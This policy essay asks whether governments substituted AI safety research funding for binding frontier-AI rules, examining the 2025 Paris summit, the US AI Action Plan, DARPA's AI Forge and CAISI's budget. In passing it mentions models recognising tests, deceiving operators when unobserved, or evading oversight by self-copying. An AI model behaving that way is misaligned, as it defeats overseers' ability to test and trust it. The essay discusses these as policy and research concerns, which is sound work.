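# Government funding of AI safety research in place of binding rules for frontier AI

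## What research funding and binding rules each do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier AI at the start of 2025 no longer does, because newer models are more capable. These models write text and software, answer questions in many subjects and carry out long tasks on a computer. They are trained by a small number of companies, called frontier developers, of which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the best known. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. At that price, hardly anyone outside the companies can repeat the work to check it.

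Governments worried about frontier AI can fund safety research or adopt binding rules, and many do both. Safety research is technical work to make AI systems understandable, reliable and harmless, or to measure whether they are. A binding rule is a legal duty on developers, backed by a penalty or an order if they break it. In 2025, several governments moved away from binding rules for frontier AI while promising money, institutes or test programmes for safety research. The best-known cases are the Paris AI Action Summit in February and the US AI Action Plan in July. On one reading, these governments offered the research in place of the rules. Whether that is right depends partly on what each instrument can do.

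### Interpretability and evaluation

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular output. It is needed because developers do not write a model's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, and what the model has learned is spread across them. An engineer can read every parameter and still not know why the model refused one request and granted another.

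The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research at universities, granted Northeastern University $9 million in 2024 for a shared platform on which researchers can run large models and observe their internal computations. Universities mostly lacked the computing power to do this. A newer NSF award gives the computer scientist Ziyu Yao $674,100 over five years to develop methods for understanding the internal mechanisms of language models (George Mason University, *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood*, 2026). The field is still young, and Bengio and colleagues warn that its techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

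An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Its designers must choose the inputs, how the model runs and how it is graded. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that even small formatting choices can shift the score considerably. Governments can fund evaluations or run them directly. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. The test covers five languages, in both text and speech.

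### What a grant does and what a rule does

A grant pays for research whose results may come later or not at all. Yao's award runs for five years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, so the models at the end of the project may have little in common with those at the start. A grant requires the researcher to do the work and account for the money, but it does not require any developer to read the results or change a product because of them. It also does not require developers to give researchers access to their models. The Northeastern platform gives researchers access to the largest open models, but not to the closed models of frontier developers.

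Governments lack both scientific knowledge and information that developers hold about their own models. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how their models performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this never becomes public, and they treat it as a separate difficulty, one that would remain even if researchers closed the gaps in the science.

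A binding rule can require AI companies to disclose information as soon as it takes effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies training large models to share the results of their safety tests with the federal government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company that departs from a voluntary agreement breaks no law, even where the agreement's text resembles a rule. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released one such agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes as a path towards self-regulation.

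Officials can enforce a duty only if they have something to check. Some current proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the ban would cover a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, and doubts that a ban without an enforceable definition would prohibit anything specific. Lorica is wary of new regulation in general, but supporters of the ban would face the same difficulty.

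What the official checks need not be the safety of the model, however. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes performance-based regulation, which penalises a firm for missing a specified result, from management-based regulation. Under the latter a firm must assess its own risks and write a plan for handling them, and it faces a penalty if it has no plan or does not follow the one it wrote. Simpler duties exist as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the possible requirements on AI companies into four groups:

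- notifying the government before a frontier training run
- informing it about physical security and cybersecurity
- reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs
- sharing the results of safety tests.

A regulator doesn't need a theory of how neural networks work to check whether a notification arrived. Judging whether the model is safe is much harder, but none of these four duties requires the regulator to do so.

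In *Management-Based Regulation*, a 2003 article on regulation in general, Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules can be effective where firms differ from one another and officials find their outputs hard to monitor. Frontier AI certainly meets the monitoring condition. But such rules require the regulator to intervene at several stages of production, and people disagree about what good management is. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), Coglianese and Crum have since applied the same reasoning to AI, and they favour leaving risk management to developers and users, provided that regulators have the capacity to keep scrutinising them. Public research funding can help build that capacity.

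The European Union's AI Act created a duty to evaluate AI models before the science of evaluation had settled. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar note that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain, which leaves providers to define much of what compliance means.

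### Substitute, complement and precondition

Research funding is a substitute when it takes the place of a rule that a government would otherwise have adopted. Suppose most members of a parliament intend to vote for a bill that would make developers show a regulator their test results before releasing a model. The government dislikes the bill and offers £100 million for a new safety institute, and the sponsors withdraw the bill. The institute may do excellent work, but its funding has still replaced a binding rule.

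Funding complements binding rules when it makes them easier to write or enforce, or more effective. Suppose the law already requires developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, but the available tests are crude and the regulator does not trust them. The government pays a university to build a better test, and the regulator adds it to its official guidance. Testing under the existing law then identifies more of the models that pose this risk.

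To call research a precondition for rules is to make a stronger claim, that no workable rule is possible until the research succeeds. Suppose legislators want to ban the release of any model that would deceive its operators whenever it expected to get away with it. Researchers tell them that questioning the model will not establish whether it would do this, that watching it during a test may not either, and that nobody can yet tell from its internal workings. Inspectors would then have no way to apply the ban.

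In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) question rules that rely on benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a score. They compare benchmarks with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know which physical factors decide the result. No comparable theory covers language models, so a good score on one set of requests guarantees little about requests with slightly different wording. To show this, the researchers took 160 test cases from AIRBench, a public collection of dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse. They produced 20 variants of each, changing the instructions and formatting but not the harmful content, and tested 11 models on them. Across the 35,200 responses, most models' safety scores varied by at least 5% with these changes alone, and one model's varied by as much as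 20%.

None of the 11 models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the percentages do not carry over to frontier AI. The worry behind them still applies, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, which makes a good test result harder to rely on.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulation through benchmarks cannot work without major breakthroughs in interpretability. But they also propose rules that need no benchmark. These would require human oversight and audits of real-world outputs for high-risk uses, and clear warnings to the user for other uses. By their account, then, the research is a precondition for one type of rule, not for regulation in general.

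Other work also links the difficulty of regulating AI to a lack of agreed measures, but differs on how serious the problem is. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects the views of critics who consider compliance with the EU's AI Act difficult or even impossible to measure, because there are no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a regulator could set a minimum standard now in fields such as the analysis of medical scans, where people can measure human and machine performance objectively. For most human activities, which have no such agreed measure, the paper suggests asking that an AI system do at least as well as a human in the same situation. Bengio and colleagues say only that the lack of quantifiable assurances makes oversight measures and testing standards "harder" to design.

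Anyone who says research must come before binding rules should name the rule in question and, ideally, the research result that would be enough to proceed with it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now the AI Security Institute, states that governments can develop effective regulatory responses to AI only if they understand the technology better than they do today. This makes better understanding a precondition for effective regulation, but the document does not specify how much understanding would be enough. Without that threshold, research can gradually become a substitute for rules as results come in and ministers ask for more.

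### Four tests for the claim that research replaced rules

Oversight here means a public body's ability to learn what a developer is doing, judge it against a standard, and make the developer change course. Four tests help establish whether a government has substituted research funding for oversight.

The stated-reason test is whether ministers or officials cited research, or the need for more of it, as grounds for not legislating. Speeches, strategy papers and veto messages are the obvious evidence, but they are imperfect because politicians may give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, or give no reason at all.

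The counterfactual test requires a rule that had a real chance and that somebody then dropped or blocked. A rule already in force and a bill with the votes to pass both qualify. A proposal that no legislature would have adopted does not qualify, however good it was, because research funding cannot displace a rule that was never going to exist.

The function test applies to the programme itself, not to the motives behind it. Oversight needs information, a standard to judge that information by, the power to compel the developer, and a consequence if the developer does not comply. Common policy instruments provide these to different degrees.

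| Instrument | Information | Standard | Power to compel | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Later, and on models the researcher can reach | Sometimes, as a proposal | No | None |
| Voluntary testing agreement | What the developer agrees to share | Possibly, by agreement | No | None in law |
| Reporting duty | Yes, on set occasions | Not for safety itself | Yes, for the information | Penalty for failing to report |
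| Performance-based rule | Yes | Yes, if someone can measure it | Yes | Penalty for missing the result |

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation that works "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". By that description it supplies information, and any power to compel developers would have to come from elsewhere. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries' safety standards on a scale from none, through vague ones that leave the detail to future development, to comprehensive and highly specific ones. A country could reach the top of that scale and still have nobody with the power to make a developer meet the standard.

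The link test is whether anyone has to act on a result, such as a public institute's finding that a new model gives serious help to someone attacking a power grid. A statute might bar the release of a model that fails the institute's tests, or require a regulator to revise its code whenever the institute publishes a better method. Without such a provision, the finding may still embarrass a company into acting, but the company is free to ignore it.

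A programme can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. Executive Order 14110 meets the counterfactual test, since a binding rule was in force and a president removed it. That does not show that the rule was removed in exchange for research funding, because the revocation came six months before the AI Action Plan. In a country where no bill had a chance of passing, a minister might cite a new institute as the reason for not legislating. That would meet the stated-reason test but not the counterfactual test.

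Different parts of a government can also make these decisions separately. A finance ministry may oppose an AI bill because it fears that companies will move abroad, while the science ministry funds interpretability research because the country's universities are good at it. The bill could then fail in the same year that the grants are awarded, even though neither decision depended on the other. Calling this a substitution would require evidence that the promise of research helped defeat the bill, such as a sponsor who withdrew because of it.

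## The 2025 Paris summit and the move from safety to opportunity

The Paris AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the third in a series of international meetings on AI. The first two, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, concentrated on safety, but most leaders in Paris talked about investment and adoption.

### What Bletchley and Seoul had promised

At the Bletchley summit, hosted by the United Kingdom in November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to each develop "risk-based policies" suited to their own laws, and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Under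 the declaration, research and policy were to proceed at the same time.

In Seoul, in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their examples were a model that helps someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Agreed thresholds would have given regulators a standard for judging developers.

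Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it measured severe risks and which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments but added that governments would obviously have to accompany them with regulation.

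Many of the companies published the frameworks they had promised, but none presented its framework in Paris, where they preferred to show new products (CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates models, links to frameworks from Amazon, IBM and Samsung. xAI's framework was still a draft, dated 20 February. A company that published nothing would have faced criticism but no penalty.

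### The declaration and the two refusals

France hosted the Paris summit, and India co-chaired it. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, compared with 100 from 30 countries at the UK's Bletchley summit, and the larger number made agreement harder. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) treats the final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, as a non-binding instrument.

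By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's statement. They wanted to widen access to AI, limit its environmental harm and make its effect on jobs positive. The concrete actions were few: a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study the labour market, and more work on the environment without substantial commitments. CSIS lists no shared risk thresholds among these actions and observes that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

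The UK and the US did not sign the declaration. Baroness Twycross (2025), a UK minister, later explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text but had refused to sign because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

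The US gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette reported. Citing reports at the time, CSIS attributes the refusal to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

### Vance's speech

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, US Vice President JD Vance (2025) began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His main points were that the US would keep its AI technology the best in the world and the first choice of other countries, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to remain free from ideological bias, and that the government would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

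His examples of harmful regulation were European laws on other subjects. He said that the Digital Services Act made companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had led some smaller firms to block European users. He also warned foreign governments that the US would not accept their "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

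Vance argued that when a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Large companies can usually absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so a demanding rule may protect them from competitors. This is a reasonable worry about a law like the GDPR, which covers firms of all sizes, but it has less force against a rule for frontier AI alone. The start-ups and graduate students Vance said he wanted to protect cannot afford to develop a leading model, so such a rule would not apply to them. It could still make it harder for a well-funded newcomer to catch up with Google or OpenAI.

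Vance best summed up his speech halfway through, when he said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, he was more conciliatory. He described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said that AI, like such weapons, is dangerous in the wrong hands but valuable in the right ones. Holding back on AI would be a mistake, he said, but this did not mean that all "concerns about safety go out the window".

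In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, took this passage seriously. He considered it in some respects stronger than the leaked draft of the summit declaration, because Vance at least admitted that there was a real problem. He also noted that Vance had stopped short of saying he was open to new regulation. Vance did not propose any research into the problem either. The protection he promised was against foreign adversaries who might steal or misuse American AI and chips.

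### Promises to simplify

Emmanuel Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors on the first evening that "we will simplify". He complained that France and Europe were usually too slow. He wanted to copy the restoration of Notre-Dame cathedral, where the government had set a deadline, streamlined procedures and put somebody in charge. He would apply this method to data centres and to the authorisations AI products need to reach the market.

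Those are mostly planning and licensing matters, and changing them would not affect any rule about the safety of frontier models. But Macron also hoped the coming European strategy would "simplify our regulations" in general, which could cover much more. The German broadcaster DW reported that in his closing address he again called for less red tape but said people would not trust AI without regulation.

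In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen defended the EU's AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national sets, and said that safety was in the interest of business. She then promised to cut red tape, but did not name any requirement she would remove.

### Where the money went

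Most of the money announced in Paris was for computing infrastructure and industry. The €109 billion Macron announced was private investment, French and foreign, in data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with French companies. Von der Leyen welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from companies and investors and added €50 billion through a new programme, InvestAI, for a total of €200 billion.

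The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a €20 billion fund, included in the total, that would pay for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models. The Commission's initial contribution would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, so part of a research budget would go towards computing infrastructure. The Commission also announced a European AI Research Council, but described its task as pooling resources and making better use of data, with no mention of safety.

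The declared public-interest money went to a new foundation, Current AI, which announced its launch in *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). It started with $400 million from the French government, other governments, philanthropic foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. It hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025).

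| Purpose | Announcement | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and industry | Investment in France | €109 billion | Private investors |
| Infrastructure and industry | European AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | Companies and investors |
| Infrastructure and industry | InvestAI | €50 billion | Initially existing EU programmes; member states may add to it |
| Infrastructure | AI factories, announced earlier | €10 billion | EU and member states |
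| Public-interest AI | Current AI | $400 million | Governments, foundations and companies |
| Safety research | No separate sum | None | Nobody |

Current AI came closest to funding safety research. Its topics include "trust and safety, and AI auditing", alongside healthcare, science and linguistic diversity, though in the technology industry "trust and safety" usually means dealing with abuse and fraud on online services. Better auditing tools might well help people who evaluate frontier models, but the foundation did not say how much it would spend on them. Its whole endowment was roughly one five-hundredth of the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced.

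China also used the summit to present a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute. CSIS mentions no budget for it and notes that it works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes. The UK institute continued, but dropped "safety" from its name within days of the summit.

On these figures, Paris is a poor example of governments funding safety research in place of rules, because investment took priority over both. Neither the €109 billion nor the €200 billion was meant to pay for making AI safer.

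### How critics and supporters reacted

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague and lacked ambition. These and other critics had reason to be disappointed, since according to CSIS the capabilities of frontier models and the risks had both grown enormously since Bletchley.

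In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green regretted the lack of progress on governance but welcomed the declaration's shift of focus away from safety.

Supporters welcomed the shift away from safety that had disappointed Amodei. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits devoted to safety. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, praised the speech for rejecting precautionary, European-style regulation. Neither argument depends on research being a better route to safety than law.

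### Did research displace a rule in Paris?

At the Paris summit, Vance, Macron, von der Leyen and the UK did not cite safety research as a reason to forgo binding rules. Vance opposed regulation on grounds of growth, competition and free speech, and Macron on grounds of speed. Von der Leyen defended the rules that the EU already had. The UK objected that the declaration did too little on security, and Twycross wrote in July 2025 that the government still intended to bring forward AI legislation. A government that wanted research to make up for missing rules would have had good reason to mention it.

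The summit also did not replace a binding rule that governments would otherwise have adopted, because none was under consideration there. Leaders cannot legislate at a summit, and the text they discussed was non-binding from the start. The US had revoked Executive Order 14110 the month before, and the EU kept its AI Act.

The work on risk thresholds was lost in Paris. If governments had agreed on thresholds there, a parliament could later have written them into law. Some people in Seoul had hoped for something like this. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said there that the companies' commitments helped to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Supporters of regulation therefore lost a possible standard, which would have been an early step towards a rule.

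Vance invited other countries to follow the American model of light regulation, and in return they could expect partnership with the country that led in AI. If this was a bargain, it did not include safety research.

### India and after

CSIS reported that some European officials were so disappointed by the Paris summit that they considered asking for an end to the series. The summits continued, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Rapport Sommet de l'IA* (2026), from the French school of economic strategy EGE, describes India's ambition to become one of the world's AI centres. India already supplies information technology services to the world, and it wants to produce strategic technologies itself, especially generative AI and high-performance computing. These aims are closer to those of France in 2025 than to those of the UK in 2023, but they do not show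 how much attention the delegates gave to safety.

Work on safety has continued alongside the leaders' meetings. The first full edition of the international scientific report that Bengio leads came out a week before the Paris summit, and a new edition followed in 2026. Developers have also continued to make joint promises, most recently in the voluntary agreement that some of them released with the White House in October 2026.

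## What the US AI Action Plan promised for safety research and what was funded

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, five months after Vance's speech in Paris. The plan recommends actions for federal agencies under three headings: innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Its introduction, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), anticipates an "industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once.

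Nobody in Paris had announced a separate sum for safety research. The Action Plan has one section on safety research and another on evaluations. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, includes the text of both in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) and classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

### The research clauses

The AI Action Plan's section on interpretability, control and robustness acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict. The plan calls for research on this problem because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the same purpose. The plan's section does not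 discuss what unpredictable models might do to the public.

Control here means techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly when somebody attacks it. The section recommends three actions:

- DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, should launch a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
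- The next national strategy for AI research should give priority to fundamental advances in these subjects.
- Five federal bodies, CAISI among them, should work with universities on a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

CAISI is a small office that tests AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

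The plan's section on evaluations assigns most of the work to NIST. Under the plan, NIST and CAISI should publish guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. NIST, the Energy Department, the NSF and other science agencies should support the science of measuring AI models. The Energy Department and the NSF should also invest in secure testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems and prepare them for the market. The Commerce Department should convene a consortium to look for better measurement techniques, and CAISI should host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.

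The frequency of those meetings is the only quantity in either section. Neither section includes a funding amount, a deadline or an obligation on developers. The funding amounts are missing partly because only Congress can appropriate federal money, but the drafters could have proposed some.

The research clauses of the AI Action Plan use the verbs "launch", "prioritize", "coordinate", "publish", "support", "convene" and "invest". The plan uses stronger language elsewhere. It recommends that the government require federally funded researchers to disclose certain datasets, and that it buy large language models only from companies whose products are objective and have no ideological slant imposed from above. Companies that want federal contracts have good reason to meet such a condition. The plan could have made safety testing a condition of the same contracts, but its research clauses include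 no such requirement.

The section on evaluations comes closest to regulation when it advises regulators to explore, over time, how evaluations could help them apply existing law to AI. A medical regulator, for example, might use a better test to decide whether diagnostic software meets an existing legal standard. Such research would complement a rule, but it would do little for the oversight of frontier AI because Congress had passed no safety standard for frontier models for regulators to apply.

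### The clauses on regulation

The AI Action Plan opens its chapter on innovation with advice on removing regulation. It argues that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. It counts the repeal of Biden's Executive Order 14110 as progress already made, and says the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

The plan's deregulation clauses are more specific than its research clauses. The plan recommends that the White House science office ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and rules, would work with every agency to identify, revise or repeal regulations that do so unnecessarily. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its powers.

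The AI Action Plan recommends that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, review all investigations it began under Biden to make sure they do not advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. It also recommends that the commission review its final orders and its settlements with companies and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. These orders and settlements are legally binding, so changing or canceling them could relieve a company of a duty it already has.

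The AI Action Plan also says that agencies with AI-related funding to distribute should "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. Agencies must act within the law, and the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan does not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, so state legislators would have had to guess which laws qualified.

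This clause offers general AI funding in return for fewer rules. It does not mention safety research, even to exempt it, so on a strict reading a university could lose an interpretability grant because its state had passed an AI law.

### Congress, the states and preemption

In May 2024, before the Action Plan, a bipartisan group of four senators led by the Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer published an AI policy roadmap that also put research spending ahead of rules. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, and left most questions about binding rules to the Senate's committees. They also supported funding for testing and for what was then the AI Safety Institute. The roadmap did not displace any frontier AI bill that was close to passing.

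Support for research on evaluations was also bipartisan by then. In December 2024, a month before Trump took office, a House task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu made 89 recommendations on AI. The House Science Committee (2026), in a briefing for a hearing on the Action Plan, noted that many of them match the plan, including the one to advance evaluations. The Trump administration therefore did not invent this research to compensate for the rules it removed.

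Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement that companies report their safety tests. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a new action plan within 180 days. The repeal left the states as the main source of new AI rules in the US.

Republicans in Congress then tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them. Preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, usually replaces state standards with a federal one, but this moratorium contained no federal safety standard for AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. The Action Plan appeared three weeks later, and its clause on state funding sought to use financial pressure to achieve some of the limits on state AI laws that Congress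 had just refused to enact.

In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made some federal broadband money unavailable to states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considered onerous, and directed agencies to examine whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants. A president cannot repeal a state law, so any lasting preemption still depended on Congress or the courts.

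### Early reactions

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed much of the Action Plan. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, its spokesman MacKenzie described the plan as a mix of innovation and oversight policies. He listed several proposals that ARI had made to the administration, including research on interpretability and control, tests of models for national security risks, and a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents.

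ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* described "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. The plan's text hardly supports this, since the section on these subjects is short and has no budget, while the instructions to remove regulation involve every federal agency. ARI was right that the White House had recognised the problem, but whether it would invest in solving it depended on DARPA, the NSF and Congress.

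### DARPA's programme

DARPA responded to the plan with AI Forge, a programme it developed with the NSF and CAISI. The programme's guide for university researchers, *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the plan's sentence on a technology development programme. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop where eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA published the list in June and intends to revise it every six months.

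DARPA argues that private industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. That is a good reason for public funding, and several of the problems are directly relevant to oversight.

One of DARPA's goals is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanism produced a model's decision, so that an operator can predict how the model will behave under stress. Many interpretability methods show only that some feature inside the model accompanied the decision. DARPA also wants to automate the work, since experts cannot explain every model by hand, but it warns that automatic explanations may be fluent but wrong and so give people false confidence.

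Another problem is how to find the cause when an AI agent fails only after a long series of steps. Researchers would have to do this without seeing inside the model. A regulator investigating an incident may well have to do the same, because developers seldom let outsiders see inside their models.

DARPA also wants evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in real use. It says today's fixed benchmarks do not do this credibly and that a capable agent can learn to recognise a test. Stanovsky and colleagues had objected to rules based on benchmarks for a similar reason. If the research succeeded, a government could write a performance-based rule with more confidence that the test predicted performance in real use.

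The programme's immediate purpose is different, however. DARPA writes for military operators who need to trust a system during a mission, and its web page, *AI Forge*, gives faster adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies as the expected benefit. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which shared the programme manager's letter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, still called the programme a "crucial step" towards using alignment research in government and military applications. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

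Frontier developers have a large role in AI Forge. They helped choose the problems, and they are to join universities and officials in a forum that identifies, funds and manages the research. DARPA tells the companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Their involvement could benefit universities, because DARPA promises them access to frontier-scale computing and models. The NSF's platform at Northeastern could not provide such access for closed models. But a regulator would have to ask whether a company should help design the methods later used to check it. The researchers are expected to release their results under open-source licences, which should at least let outsiders inspect and use the methods.

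AI Forge projects are small and short. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June 2026 request for information from universities, describes several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more each, for projects lasting up to one year. In the first round, a project could cost no more than $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but excluding computing costs, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. DARPA's request does not give a total budget, but ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million before computing, far less than developing a single leading model.

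Nearly 130 universities responded to the request, and each could submit only one proposal per round. In late August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Nine were in California, which has its own frontier AI law, so the programme had evidently not excluded universities from that state.

By the autumn DARPA had drawn up problems for a second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that DARPA had added a fourth subject, AI assurance, which means evidence that a system remains trustworthy as conditions change. The new list also includes controlling AI systems that do research and development on their own. The schedule for the next round was due on 23 October. Revising the list every six months is a sensible way to keep up with the technology, though researchers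 still need time to do the work.

NSF says the control research aims for "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model's behaviour stays within limits. Its grants outside AI Forge are harder to credit to the Action Plan, because the Northeastern platform is older than the plan and Yao's award came from a long-standing scheme for early-career academics.

### CAISI's budget

For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement. Of this, "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to the agreement as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have complied while spending less than that on CAISI.

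The funding came late. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), from an association of social science organisations, describes a 43-day government shutdown that ended with a temporary budget lasting until 30 January 2026. In October, during the shutdown, the Commerce Department sent layoff notices to several hundred employees, but the law that reopened the government reversed them. The department has tens of thousands of employees, so we can infer little from the total about an office as small as CAISI.

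For 2027 the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Only part of this money would go to safety research. CAISI would test commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but it would also analyse Chinese models, assess the state of AI progress and promote the worldwide adoption of American AI.

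The same request would cut NIST's overall funding, as figures from Gates and Szakal show. The figures are in millions of dollars and exclude projects that individual members of Congress requested.

| NIST funding | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
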